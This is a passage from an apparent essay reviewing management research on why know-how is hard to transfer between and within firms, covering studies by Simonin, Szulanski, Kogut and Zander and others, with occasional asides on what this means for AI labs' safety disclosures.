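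In both studies, companies whose managers disagreed more tended to earn lower returns. In King and Zeithaml's study, the correlation between disagreement and performance was −0.37 for top managers and −0.45 for middle managers. In the Greek study, the figures were −0.35 and −0.36. Confusion inside the firm therefore seems to have lowered returns more than it raised them by keeping rivals out.

Tacitness, by contrast, correlated positively with company success (0.41 to 0.46 across the two studies). Managers at more successful companies were more likely to say that nobody could write a useful manual for their most important skills, or that a competitor could not acquire them from trade publications. Together, the results suggest that managers at a successful firm tend to agree on which skills matter even when they think those skills are hard to write down. That would help the firm, because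 managers could direct money and people to the right skills without being able to give them away in a document.

I wouldn't put much weight on these correlations. Theriou and colleagues counted results as significant at the 10% level and studied only 15 companies. They had also proposed that disagreement might either help or harm performance, which calls for a two-sided test. On that test, correlations as large as their two disagreement figures would arise by chance almost one time in five. The studies also found opposite correlations with performance for skills that middle managers located in the company's culture, 0.37 in King and Zeithaml's sample and −0.38 in the Greek one.

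Even a strong correlation between managers' agreement and company performance would not show which causes the other. Success may produce agreement, because a profitable company can settle on a flattering story that nobody has a reason to challenge. More importantly, these studies measure whether managers agree, not whether they are right. Even if Bessemer's staff had all agreed that the air blast made good steel, the result would still have depended on the ore.

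Experiments can help a firm learn which practices produce its results, but interactions between practices limit what it can learn. Suppose two inspections catch the same fault. If the firm drops either one, the other still catches the fault, so both would seem useless in a test that removes one step at a time. If the firm then drops both, faulty goods reach its customers. Testing every combination of 20 yes-or-no choices would take more than a million trials. An AI lab has the same problem when it removes one ingredient at a time from a training recipe, and each full-scale trial is far more expensive.

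### Teaching and secrecy when the owner is unsure

An owner who does not know which practices matter can try to teach them all, which is slow and expensive, or choose some and perhaps leave out an essential one. If the transfer fails, neither side can tell whether the recipient made a mistake or the instructions were incomplete. According to Uygur, Szulanski's measure of difficulty rose with causal ambiguity at every stage of transfers within firms, where both sides usually want the transfer to work.

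The owner's judgment about what to keep secret is just as unreliable. An owner who believes the blast makes the steel will guard the design of the vessel but talk freely about the ore. Similarly, an AI lab that misunderstood why a training run succeeded could reveal an important data source in a safety document because it thought the source was unimportant.

The value of a disclosed detail also depends on how much the rival has already got right. Suppose again that there are 20 linked choices, and that a rival has to guess one of them at even odds. If it gets each of the other 19 right 95% of the time, learning the missing choice raises its chance of complete success from 19% to 38%. For a weaker rival that gets each right 70% of the time, the chance rises from about 0.06% to 0.11%. The chance doubles in both cases, but the weaker rival will still almost certainly fail. To judge whether a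 detail is safe to reveal, the owner would need to know which choices matter and how much each competitor has already got right.

Firms do have a reason to find out why they succeed. McEvily, Das and McCabe (2000), in *Avoiding Competence Substitution Through Knowledge Sharing*, argue that causal ambiguity deters imitation but may leave a firm more vulnerable to a rival that replaces its skill with something else. They recommend identifying the causes of good performance and using that knowledge to make the firm's commitments to important stakeholders more credible. But an explanation can be much easier to pass on than the practice it explains. Once the cause was known, a single sentence saying that Bessemer's process needed ore low in impurities could have saved a licensee months of making brittle steel, and it would have helped a competitor just as much.

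## Simonin's surveys of strategic alliances

Bernard Simonin, a management scholar at Tufts University, surveyed executives at about 150 multinationals about whether an alliance partner's methods were clear and whether their own firm could now use them. Executives can usually judge this after several years in an alliance. He used their answers to test ideas about tacitness and causal ambiguity that other scholars had mostly developed from theory or single cases. The surveys centre on knowledge ambiguity, which is how unclear and hard to transfer a partner's know-how seems to the firm trying to learn it.

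Knowledge ambiguity describes how unclear an alliance partner's know-how is to the learner. The partner may understand its own process very well while the learner finds it baffling, perhaps because the learner's engineers have never worked with the material. Two firms could therefore learn from the same partner and report different levels of ambiguity.

### Putting ambiguity in the middle

Earlier research had generally assumed a direct link between each obstacle and the outcome, as Simonin (1999), in *Ambiguity and the process of knowledge transfer in strategic alliances*, points out. On that view, tacit know-how transfers badly because it is tacit, and know-how from a distant culture transfers badly because of the distance. Simonin proposed that such conditions make know-how ambiguous, and that the ambiguity then blocks the transfer. The model has seven of them:

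- tacitness
- asset specificity
- complexity
- the learner's lack of prior experience with this kind of know-how
- partner protectiveness, meaning the partner's efforts to keep its know-how to itself
- cultural distance between the partners' countries
- organisational distance between the partners' ways of doing business

Tacitness, specificity and complexity are Reed and DeFillippi's three sources of ambiguity.

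Suppose a carmaker wants to learn how its partner paints doors. The partner's painters judge the thickness of the coat by eye and have no manual. If the carmaker's engineers go home unsure what the painters were looking for, their own paint will peel. In Simonin's model, an unwritten skill like this is hard to transfer only because it causes such confusion. A month of painting alongside the partner's staff might clear up the confusion, and the transfer would then work even though the skill was still unwritten.

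Statisticians call this full mediation. Let a be the effect of tacitness on ambiguity, b the effect of ambiguity on transfer, and c any effect of tacitness on transfer that does not pass through ambiguity. The total effect of tacitness on transfer is then ab + c, and full mediation means c is zero. If c were negative, tacit know-how would be hard to acquire even for a firm that found it perfectly clear, perhaps because its staff still needed years of practice.

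Simonin estimated the model with structural equation modelling. Ambiguity cannot be observed directly, so researchers using this method ask several questions about it, then treat what the answers have in common as the measure of ambiguity and the rest as error. They estimate all the links in the model together to separate the effect of tacitness from that of complexity. They then compare the correlations the model implies with those in the data. A close match supports the model, but a different model might match just as well.

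In a sample of 147 multinationals surveyed about technological know-how, Simonin found that ambiguity fully mediated the effects of tacitness, prior experience, complexity, cultural distance and organisational distance on knowledge transfer. Asset specificity and partner protectiveness are not on that list. Protectiveness may be absent because a partner can refuse to teach, which stops a transfer without making the know-how any less clear, although a secretive partner should also cause confusion.

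It is safer to conclude that most of the measured effect of tacitness passed through ambiguity than that all of it did. Researchers report full mediation when they cannot distinguish the direct effect from zero. With 147 firms, they could easily miss a direct effect of −0.1, on a scale where −1 would usually mean a perfect inverse relationship.

The effects also varied with three moderators: the firm's skill at running alliances (its collaborative know-how), its learning capacity, and how long the alliance had lasted. Simonin (1997), in *The importance of collaborative know-how*, surveyed 151 firms and concluded that experience with alliances is not enough for a firm to get the most from collaboration. A firm may not get better at running alliances unless it draws lessons from its past ones.

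A companion study, *Transfer of Marketing Know-How in International Strategic Alliances* (Simonin, 1999), applied the same seven conditions to marketing know-how, which might include judging which products will sell in a foreign city. In a sample of 151 multinationals, tacitness consistently had the strongest effect. Among the weaker effects, that of cultural distance depended on the firm's experience of collaboration, that of asset specificity depended on the age of the alliance, and that of prior experience depended on the size of the firm.

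The marketing study explains what makes know-how ambiguous, but not how much the firms learned. Its abstract nonetheless calls tacitness the most significant determinant of "knowledge transferability", treating ambiguity and difficulty of transfer as the same thing. The technology study tests whether they are.

### The learner's determination

Five years later, Simonin (2004), in *An empirical investigation of the process of knowledge transfer*, returned to technological know-how and paid more attention to the learner. The sample was again 147 multinationals. Simonin kept only two of the earlier model's seven sources of ambiguity, tacitness and partner protectiveness.

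The new model added learning intent, which is how determined a firm is to learn from its partner. Some firms enter an alliance to acquire a skill, while others only want to share costs or reach a market. Simonin also divided learning capacity into three parts: the people and equipment a firm assigns to learning, the rules and rewards that encourage it, and staff attitudes towards it. He found that learning intent was the main driver of transfer and ambiguity the main impediment.

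A condition that affects transfer only through ambiguity usually has a weaker effect on transfer than on ambiguity. Suppose that a one standard deviation increase in tacitness raised ambiguity by half a standard deviation, and that a one standard deviation increase in ambiguity lowered transfer by half. The increase in tacitness would then lower transfer by only a quarter of a standard deviation. If learning intent raised transfer as strongly as ambiguity lowered it, a firm could offset that loss by raising its learning intent by half a standard deviation.

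This matters for any argument that tacitness protects a firm from its rivals. An AI lab reading a competitor's document would almost certainly intend to learn from it, but would lack the competitor's cooperation. The firms in the survey had at least some cooperation from their partners, so the finding about intent may not apply to a reader working alone.

The effects of partner protectiveness and learning capacity on transfer varied with the firm's learning culture, its size, the structure of the alliance and whether the partners were competitors. Simonin's abstract does not list the effect of ambiguity among those that varied.

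A survey taken at one moment may understate the effect of protectiveness on learning. Partners may become more guarded when they notice the other firm learning quickly, which would pair some of the most protective partners with some of the best learners. Comparing competitors with other partners is also difficult, because firms choose their partners and might ally with a competitor only where they expect to learn something.

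### Relying on executives' answers

Knowledge ambiguity covers both how unclear know-how seems and how hard it seems to transfer, so using it to explain poor transfer is partly circular. Suppose a survey measured ambiguity by asking executives how clear the links are between causes and effects in a partner's know-how, and how easily that know-how transfers. An executive whose firm had learned a lot would naturally say that the know-how transferred easily, so part of any correlation between ambiguity and transfer would come from measuring transfer twice.

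Suppose, for illustration, that unclear causes and effects correlate with transfer at −0.2, while answers to the question about easy transfer, scored so that higher means harder, correlate with it at −0.6. If answers to the two questions correlate with each other at 0.5, their average would correlate with transfer at −0.46. A reader would see a strong effect of ambiguity, although unclear causes and effects had only a weak effect.

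A researcher could test this better by reporting answers to the question about causes and effects separately, or by asking the engineers to explain how the partner's process works and grading their explanations. Grading would also identify engineers who were confident but wrong.

One executive at the learning firm supplied all the answers, including those about the partner. An executive pleased with the alliance may remember the know-how as clear, the firm as eager to learn, and the results as excellent. These answers would correlate even if clarity, eagerness and results had no effect on one another. The studies of managers in textile companies, hospitals and road haulage also show how much colleagues can disagree about their own firm, let alone about another firm.

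Asking the partner as well would have helped, because the teaching firm knows what it withheld and could say whether the learner had mastered the process or only thought so.

The executives answered only once, so the data can't show whether ambiguity came before poor transfer or after it. In Simonin's model, tacitness leads to ambiguity, which leads to poor transfer. But executives whose firm failed to learn might instead conclude afterwards that the know-how had been unclear, and then rate it as hard to write down. Both explanations can produce the same correlations among tacitness, ambiguity and transfer. Researchers could separate them by asking about ambiguity at the start of an alliance and about transfer several years later.

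The models also leave out how partners shared the know-how. Partners in an alliance can send documents, but they can also visit each other, train each other's staff and work side by side. A single estimate for all of these combined does not show how much a firm would learn from documents alone. The stories of the laser builders suggest that it would learn less, but they are a different kind of evidence from surveys.

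### One survey or several

Simonin's four papers may all draw on one set of questionnaires, which would make their similar conclusions weaker support than four independent studies. The 1999 technology study and the 2004 study both examine technological know-how in a sample of 147 multinationals. The marketing study and the 1997 study of collaborative know-how both have samples of 151 firms. A single survey with separate blocks of questions on technology and marketing would produce numbers like these if a few executives skipped the technology block.

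The dates also suggest that the papers draw on the same survey. The library catalogue EconBiz lists a 1991 work in which Simonin already took a "structural approach" to knowledge transfer in international alliances, and it lists Simonin's marketing study under 1990. This evidence doesn't prove that the papers share respondents, but it makes a common survey from around 1990 quite likely.

If the 2004 results come from a second model of the same answers used in 1999, they do not confirm the earlier results. The marketing study would still add something, because the executives were describing a different kind of know-how. But an executive inclined to call everything about a partner vague would have done so in both the technology and the marketing questions, and tacitness would then look important for both.

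A survey from 1990 would also describe firms that worked without shared online code, video calls or instant translation. These tools have probably made distance less of an obstacle. Their effect on tacitness is less obvious, since they make it easier to ask an expert and give people less reason to write things down.

### A replication in Indonesia

Alamsyah, Supratikno and Wijanto (2006) provide independent evidence in *Peranan Ambiguity dalam Proses Alih Pengetahuan Melalui Aliansi Stratejik*. They adapted Simonin's questionnaire for the partner companies of one international oil company in Indonesia, approached 170 firms, received 97 replies and analysed 95. Nearly all the respondents were general managers, directors or more senior executives. The 57% response rate is high for a survey of senior executives, but the sample is narrow because all the firms deal with the same oil company.

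Ambiguity was again associated with poorer transfer, with a coefficient of −0.32. The findings on what causes ambiguity were less consistent between the surveys. In the table, a t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and researchers usually look for a t-value above 2 or below −2.

| Proposed cause of ambiguity | Effect in Simonin's 1999 technology study | Coefficient in Alamsyah and colleagues | t-value |
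|---|---|---|---|
| Tacitness | Yes | 0.43 | 1.95 |
| Asset specificity | No | 0.30 | 2.04 |
| Complexity | Yes | −0.24 | −1.63 |
| Prior experience | Yes | −0.30 | −3.01 |
| Partner protectiveness | No | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| Cultural distance | Yes | −0.13 | −1.32 |
| Organisational distance | Yes | 0.28 | 1.32 |

Alamsyah and colleagues say that their findings corroborate Simonin's, but the two studies agree on three causes out of seven. Tacitness and prior experience mattered in both, and protectiveness mattered in neither. Including tacitness means accepting a t-value just under 2, which is reasonable because theory had predicted the direction of the effect. Some of the disagreements may not be real, because the estimates are imprecise. For example, organisational distance had almost the same coefficient as asset specificity but a wider margin of error.

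The most awkward result is that more complex know-how appeared slightly less ambiguous. Alamsyah and colleagues suggest that complexity in Indonesian business has more to do with administration and decision-making than with the work itself. They explain the missing effect of protectiveness by noting that the local firms did not compete with their foreign partners, who therefore had little to hide. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. The partnerships may also have involved less technical learning than those Simonin studied, since 40 were marketing agreements, 30 were joint ventures, and only three were agreements to develop something together.

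The Indonesian study's evidence for mediation is weaker than it first appears. The researchers conclude that ambiguity carries the effect of the other conditions, but their model has no direct links from those conditions to transfer, so it could not have detected a direct effect of tacitness. A missing link can make a model fit the data poorly, and the fit here was mixed. A test of exact fit rejected the model (p = 0.011), and four of the other measures fell short of the researchers' thresholds. After dropping weak questions, they also had only one left for ambiguity. If that question touched on how easily the know-how could be transferred, the coefficient of −0.32 would partly relate transfer to itself.

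To test the moderators, Alamsyah and colleagues split the firms into high and low groups and checked whether the model fitted better when its eight coefficients could differ between the groups. They found no significant difference for collaborative know-how, learning capacity or trust. The test was unlikely to detect an effect of trust, since even the low-trust group averaged 15.4 points out of 18. They did find a significant difference for the age of the alliance (p = 0.025), where one group averaged 3.8 years with a partner and the other 16.5.

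The researchers take this to mean that ambiguity falls as an alliance grows older. Their test does not establish that, because it compares the strength of the links in the two groups, not the levels of ambiguity. With four tests, there is also about a one-in-ten chance that at least one would produce a p-value this low by luck.

### Pooled results

*Inter- and Intra-organizational knowledge transfer* (Van Wijk, Jansen and Lyles, 2008) was the first meta-analysis of knowledge transfer within and between firms. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many studies, usually giving more weight to larger samples. This one examined how transfer was related to features of the knowledge, the organisations and the networks connecting them. The strength of these relationships depended on whether the transfer crossed a firm's boundary, which direction the knowledge moved, and which measures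 researchers used.

That last result is a reason to distrust any single figure for the effect of ambiguity. If the answer changes with the measure, an average over many studies depends partly on which questionnaires were popular. Pooling studies reduces chance error, which is a real problem in a sample of 95 or 147, but it doesn't correct a flaw that the studies share, such as asking one person about both ambiguity and learning. An analyst who entered each of Simonin's papers as a separate study would probably also count the same executives more than once.

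Li, Chang and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-analytic comparison on the influencing factors of knowledge transfer*, pooled 69 studies to test whether the factors that influence transfer differ by culture. They compared individualist societies where people are less accepting of hierarchy with collectivist societies where people are more accepting of it. Ambiguity affected transfer across these settings, as did trust, the strength of ties between the parties and a shared way of thinking. The relationship between ambiguity and transfer is therefore not limited to executives in one culture. But the analysis uses correlations with general success in transfer, so it provides little evidence on whether ambiguity makes learning slower, more expensive or less complete.

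A larger and more recent meta-analysis, *Knowledge transfer as a dynamic capability* (Kowshik, Chew and Lee, 2025), does not settle that either. It reviewed 129 studies in international settings, but examined what transfer does for organisations rather than what hinders it.

### Two kinds of unclear know-how

Better data would still leave some difficulty, because "ambiguity" can mean more than one thing. Law (2014), in *The problem with knowledge ambiguity*, complains that researchers tend to reduce it to causal ambiguity or tacitness. Law separates component ambiguity, or uncertainty about what the knowledge contains, from causal ambiguity, which Law defines as uncertainty about how to use it. This definition of causal ambiguity is a little broader than uncertainty about which actions produce a result.

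Suppose a partner's recipe calls for "conditioned" resin. A reader who doesn't know the term faces component ambiguity, which a one-line definition would remove. Another reader may know what conditioned resin is but not whether the recipe will work in a different mould. That reader needs trials, or advice from someone who has run them. If a survey's only question were whether the know-how is easily transferable, both readers might give the same answer, and a firm could not tell from it which kind of help it needed.

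Law proposes this division without testing it on firms, but it is still useful for judging documents. A lab that wanted others to learn from its safety report could clear up much of the component ambiguity by defining its terms and describing its set-up. Causal ambiguity would be harder to remove in writing, especially if the lab did not know which parts of a safeguard made it effective.

Ho, Ghauri and Kafouros (2019), in *Knowledge Acquisition in International Strategic Alliances*, define ambiguity as the perceived difficulty of understanding what a partner's knowledge does and how to use it. This definition leaves out ease of transfer, so in principle it avoids the risk of correlating transfer with itself. They found that the effect of ambiguity on what a firm acquires depends on the firm's absorptive capacity, so the same ambiguity may hinder one firm more than another.

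They also found that firms can reduce ambiguity by choosing partners from a similar institutional setting (similar laws, regulations and business customs) and by building strong relationships with them. Many frontier AI labs already have similar settings. Several are American companies that work under the same laws and hire engineers with similar training. They would therefore probably find one another's know-how clearer than Simonin's multinationals found their foreign partners'. This would help a lab learn from a rival's safety report, and also help it pick up things the rival had not meant to reveal.

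## Transfers that both sides want, inside firms and between them

Alliance partners often have reasons to hold something back, since they may later compete. Divisions of the same company have fewer such reasons, yet General Motors had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between divisions, and IBM had only limited success moving redesigned logistics processes between business units. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, gives both examples and adds that one unit quite often performs twice as well as an otherwise comparable unit in the same company.

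Szulanski calls the difficulty people experience in an attempted transfer "stickiness." Managers usually blame bad motives, such as jealousy between divisions or the "not invented here" syndrome, in which people reject a method because it came from elsewhere. If they were right, companies could solve most of the problem with better incentives, and two firms that wanted to teach each other would have little trouble.

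### Eight companies and 122 transfers

Szulanski surveyed eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox, about 122 transfers of 38 practices. The practices included software development procedures, drawing standards and a cost accounting method. All of them needed many people, because Szulanski had excluded anything one person could do alone.

For each transfer, one questionnaire went to the unit that already had the practice (the source), one to the recipient and one to a third party. Companies returned 271 questionnaires (61%), including 110 from sources and 101 from recipients. Simonin, by contrast, had relied only on the learner's account.

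The questions covered nine possible barriers and five measures of difficulty. One measure covered problems with the outcome, such as delays, overspending and disappointed recipients. The other four covered difficulty at successive stages of the transfer: up to the decision to go ahead, from the decision to the first day of use, from first use to satisfactory results, and afterwards, as the practice became routine.

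Szulanski compared the barriers using canonical correlation. This method weights each barrier and each measure of difficulty so that the weighted total for the barriers correlates as strongly as possible with the weighted total for the difficulties. A barrier with a larger weight contributes more to that correlation.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
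| Arduous relationship between source and recipient | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Company does little to support transfers | 0.10 |
| Practice has no proven record | 0.09 |
| Recipient doubts the source's reliability | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient is poor at keeping new practices in use | −0.25 |

The source's lack of motivation had the smallest weight, about a tenth of the weight for the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity. The two weighted totals correlated at 0.87, but this overstates the relationship because the weights are the ones that give the highest correlation. The nine barriers accounted for about 55% of the variation in the five measures of difficulty, which is still a lot for a survey.

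The negative weight is odd, since it means recipients that were bad at keeping new practices in use reported less difficulty. Szulanski's explanation is that companies described these transfers only four to eight months after first use, when a unit that is good at maintaining its routines may still be struggling to give up the old ones.

### How far to trust the weights

The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, mostly because people had skipped questions about the outcome. Szulanski repeated it without the outcome measure, which left 142 usable questionnaires. The three largest barriers kept their order, but some of the others changed places, and Szulanski concluded that the sample might be too small to establish the weights of any barriers except the top three. Even 142 probably overstates the number of independent observations, because up to three questionnaires could describe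 each transfer.

The small weight for the source's motivation also reflects which transfers were sampled. Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to share practices and were already trying to do so. If nearly all the sources were willing, differences in willingness could explain little of the difficulty, even if an unwilling source would have done a lot of damage. The survey mostly missed transfers that the companies had abandoned, and an uncooperative source is one likely reason for abandoning a transfer. Szulanski also asked companies to prefer transfers that had shown signs of difficulty, so the survey can't show how often transfers inside firms go wrong.

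The wording of the questions makes knowledge and motives even harder to separate. Szulanski counts an arduous relationship as a knowledge barrier, on the grounds that a good relationship is a channel for knowledge. But two of the three questions about it were on whether each side sought or avoided collaboration, which sounds at least as much like motivation. The measures of difficulty also included a question about whether the source was reluctant to share crucial knowledge.

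The measure of causal ambiguity has a similar problem. Some of its questions were about whether people knew why an action led to a result, while others were about whether useful manuals existed and described what people really did. A practice that everyone understood but nobody had written down would therefore have scored as partly ambiguous. The weight of 0.34 reflects both causal ambiguity and missing documents.

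The survey is a poor guide to how much motives matter in general, and Szulanski's advice to put money into learning and relationships as well as incentives depends partly on that comparison. But the survey is close to the right test for two firms that both want a transfer, because the companies in it were keen and their units could talk freely. Even there, the recipient's lack of knowledge was associated with a great deal of difficulty.

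### What a willing transfer costs

*Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) measures the difficulty of transferring a manufacturing technology between plants in different countries by the cost of the resources a successful transfer requires. Kogut and Zander cite this study for transfer costs of 2 to 59% of a project's total. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) reports the same range and an average of 19%, but counts 26 projects, while Kogut and Zander count 27.

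That money paid for conveying and absorbing methods of organisation, quality control and manufacturing procedures, but not for knowledge already contained in machinery, blueprints or technical specifications. So even with the drawings and full cooperation on both sides, the firms typically spent almost a fifth of the budget on getting the rest of the know-how to the new plant.

Transfer costs fell with experience, and they were also lower for older technologies and when more firms used something similar. Kogut and Zander suggest that age and the number of firms both matter because people have usually written down more about older technologies. On Teece's evidence, a new technique that only two or three firms use would be among the most expensive to teach.

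Szulanski objects that cost is a poor measure of difficulty, because nobody knows what the same transfer would have cost if it had gone smoothly. A high cost may just reflect the size of the factory. Teece's measure also leaves out failed attempts, much as Szulanski's survey did, so both studies probably understate how badly a willing transfer can go.

### Copying first and adapting later

A firm that wants to repeat its own success has to decide what to copy. Winter and Szulanski call the correct answer the "Arrow core", after the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) describes it as the full and correct specification of the features of a business that can be replicated and the settings where they work best. Nobody can know its contents in advance, so a firm starts with a template, a working example that approximates the core, and learns from experience.

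Winter and Szulanski (2001) argue in *Replication as Strategy* that chains such as McDonald's first create and refine a way of doing business, and only then hold it steady and copy it on a large scale. Because of this early exploration, the chains do more, in their view, than exploit a simple formula.

A template helps because it contains details that nobody thought to mention. Von Hippel quotes a scientist whom Collins interviewed about copying a gravity wave detector. The scientist said that how the builder glued on the sensors might matter, and that the builder might forget to mention that a technician always puts a copy of the journal *Physical Review* on top of them for weight. Someone in the laboratory might notice the journal.

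Exact copying also helps when the copy fails, because the recipient can compare it with the original. Suppose a factory copies a process but makes five deliberate changes to suit local conditions, and the product comes out faulty. Any one of the changes or any combination could be responsible, which makes 31 possibilities before counting accidental errors. A factory that had copied the process exactly and then made one change would have only that change to investigate. If Bessemer's licensees had begun with Swedish ore, they would have made good steel first and discovered the problem as soon as they switched to a cheaper ore.

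Many managers would rather adapt a practice from the start. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, they reason that the people at a local branch know their market best and so can best judge which procedures to keep. Szulanski and Jensen (2006), in *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer*, point out that this approach assumes people can get a modified practice working without consulting a working example. Local staff may understand their customers very well and still not know which parts of the original practice made it succeed.

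Jensen and Szulanski (2007) studied something close to an experiment at Rank Xerox. Over eight years, the company made three successive attempts to spread practices across 15 countries in western Europe, varying its use of templates. The results supported the idea that a template makes marketing practices easier to transfer. The template also seemed to persuade people to adopt the practices, a benefit the original theory had not mentioned. But the study covered only one company, which chose when to use a template, and other things may have changed between attempts.

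Studies with larger samples reached similar conclusions. Jensen and Szulanski (2004), in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices in Cross-Border Knowledge Transfers*, analysed 122 internal transfers and found that adapting a practice made it harder to transfer across borders, although they had expected the opposite. Winter, Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen linked inaccurate copying to failure in a large study of franchises. Their paper is also called *Reproducing Knowledge* but is unrelated to Rivkin's simulation.

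Neither result shows whether the changes or the problems came first. People may change a practice because its transfer is going badly, and a franchise outlet may try something new because it is losing money. In the 2004 study, part of the link between adaptation and difficulty may also come from the questionnaire. Szulanski's 1996 measures of difficulty included whether the recipient had made unnecessary modifications and whether altering the practice had created further problems. If Jensen and Szulanski used the same questions, units that adapted more would have scored higher on difficulty almost by definition.

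The argument for copying first follows from not knowing which parts matter, so it doesn't depend on these correlations. But it assumes that the recipient can see the original and has the resources to reproduce it. A retail chain unit copying another unit usually can and does. An AI lab reading another lab's account of a safety test has only that account, and may be unable to make an exact copy of the test because its own model and tools are different.

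### Visits, and when to make them

Documents also transfer know-how poorly because the writer cannot predict which facts the reader will need. Von Hippel describes a study he and Marcie Tyre did of 27 breakdowns in machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who designed the machines worked in a laboratory two or three hours' drive from the factories. The work of finding a fault moved between factory and laboratory about twice on average, and as many as seven times.

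None of the facts that the engineers needed from the factory was very hard to send, but they could not tell which ones they needed until they had watched the machine fail, run a test and thought about the result back at the laboratory. A factory manager who tried to write down everything relevant in advance would have had to describe the whole factory. Frequent exchanges, each of which might have fitted on a page, could supply facts as the engineers discovered they needed them, which a long report could not.

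Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen (2016), in *Overcoming Stickiness*, asked whether the timing of contact matters. They examined 2,711 uses of transfer methods in 116 transfers of 37 practices, and rated each method by how much opportunity it gave people to exchange tacit knowledge. A company "front-loads" a transfer if it provides more of that opportunity before deciding to go ahead than while putting the practice in place. For example, it might send engineers to watch the original first and rely on manuals later. A company that does the reverse "back-loads" the transfer.

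Front-loading made transfers easier when causal ambiguity was high, plausibly because people who do not know which parts of a practice matter need to see it working before they can plan what to move. But it made transfers harder when the relationship was arduous, perhaps because early contact gave two units that disliked working together more occasions to quarrel. Two AI labs might be both unsure why a safeguard works and wary of each other, in which case the first finding would favor front-loading and the second would count against it.

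These 116 transfers took place in eight companies, and the 2004 study of adaptation used 122 transfers. The numbers are so close to those of the 1996 survey that all three studies probably use much the same survey responses. The later papers address new questions, but anything unusual about those eight companies would affect all three studies.

### Whether the firm's boundary makes a difference

All of this evidence on timing comes from inside companies. The same practice might be harder to teach to another firm, even if both sides were equally willing. Kogut and Zander interpreted their survey of Swedish innovations this way.

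Of the 82 transfers Kogut and Zander recorded, 41 went to wholly owned subsidiaries, 26 to licensees, 12 to joint ventures and three to firms under other kinds of contract. They scored each technology on how much of it was documented, how easily new workers could learn it and how complex it was, then estimated how each score changed the odds that a subsidiary would receive it.

All three had clear effects. By their estimates, if a technology had an even chance of going to a subsidiary, a codification score one standard deviation higher would lower that chance to about one in three, and a complexity score one standard deviation higher would raise it to nearly two in three. The technology's age and the number of earlier transfers, which had mattered for the costs in Teece's study, made no detectable difference here.

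The estimates are probably less certain than they look. The 82 transfers involved only 35 innovations, and a technology that went to six countries would have counted six times with the same scores for codification and complexity. The study also recorded where firms sent their technology, not how well recipients learned to use it. A manager who believed licensees could not use an undocumented process would keep it inside the firm whether or not the belief was true.

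Kogut and Zander had no detailed data on the recipients. This is a serious gap because absorptive capacity had the largest weight in Szulanski's survey. A subsidiary has often worked with its parent's technology for years, while a licensee may be seeing it for the first time. The advantage of transferring technology within the firm could come largely from this familiarity. If so, an outside firm that already did similar work might learn as easily as a subsidiary.

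Joint ventures fall between the two, since the partners own them together. When Kogut and Zander grouped the 12 joint ventures with the subsidiaries, their results weakened. Kogut and Zander suggest that a boundary remains between partners even in a shared venture, and that firms therefore still prefer to keep their least codified knowledge in plants they own outright. With so few joint ventures, the weaker results might equally be due to chance or to the uneven groups of 53 and 29 that the regrouping produced.

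Other studies show the same general pattern. Pedro Mendi examined technology contracts between Spanish companies and their foreign parents and, according to the Spanish business school IESE, found that affiliated firms were more likely than unaffiliated ones to trade know-how. Kogut and Zander also cite a 1984 study by Davidson and McFetridge, in which firms that had transferred technology to outsiders before were more likely to do so again. Kogut and Zander interpret this to mean that a firm that has paid to write down its knowledge for one licensee can reuse the documents for the next. The difficulty of transferring know-how between firms would then depend partly on past spending, and two firms could reduce it by exchanging know-how regularly.

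David Mowery, Joanne Oxley and Brian Silverman compared types of alliance in 1996. Like Özman and Llerena, they used patent citations, here to see whether the partners' technologies overlapped more after the alliance than before. Partners transferred more capability to each other when the alliance involved equity than when it relied on contracts alone, and absorptive capacity helped to explain how much some partners learned.

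Equity's advantage has several possible explanations. Shared ownership gives each partner a reason to want the other to succeed, and a joint venture often puts both firms' engineers in the same building. Firms that plan to teach each other a lot may also choose equity for that reason. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of ownership from the effects of willingness and daily contact. A better test would compare transfers of the same practice to a subsidiary and to an equally experienced outside firm, with the same number of visits to each.

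Mowery, Oxley and Silverman also found that in a substantial share of alliances the partners' technologies became less similar. This fits the idea that some firms form alliances so that each can specialise and rely on the other's skill without acquiring it. Such an alliance can succeed with little transfer, because neither side is trying to learn from the other.

Engineers who want to learn may ask a competitor's staff directly. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, observes that when a firm lacks some know-how, its engineers typically can't find it in publications, because much of it is too specialised. They must develop it themselves or ask other specialists, and those who know most about the problem often work for firms that make similar products.

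## How know-how reaches rivals without being shared

An engineer who asks a competitor's staff for help gets it only if someone there agrees. Rivals can also learn without anyone's agreement. They can hire people away, buy a product and take it apart, or notice that it sells and start work on their own version. A company that needs two years to teach a process to its own new factory can't conclude that a rival with no teacher would need much longer, unless the rival has to learn the same thing in the same way.

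### Swedish innovations and their imitators

In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, Zander and Kogut (1995) studied both speeds using the same questionnaires on 35 Swedish innovations as in their work on subsidiaries and licensees. According to that work, the innovations came from an existing list of 100 major ones, chosen for annual sales of at least $3.5 million, a patent and growing revenue. The researchers kept only those introduced after 1960, so that engineers who knew the history could still answer. They identified 44 at 20 firms, and 80% responded. The products included a milk sterilizer, an air-cushioned lawn mower, several drugs and Ericsson's AXE telephone exchange.

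The engineers rated four statements about how easily a firm could codify its manufacturing, including whether a useful manual could be written and whether extensive documentation of the critical steps already existed. The codification score therefore combines how easily a firm could document its process with how much it already had. Five more statements measured how easily the firm could teach its manufacturing, for example whether new workers could learn the job by talking to skilled ones or needed more than vocational training.

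Firms moved technology abroad faster when it was easier to codify and teach. Competitors imitated a product sooner when knowledge of the manufacturing process was common among them, and later when the innovator kept recombining its skills to improve the product or the process. Zander and Kogut also tested whether ease of codifying and teaching affected imitation, but they do not report it as a determinant.

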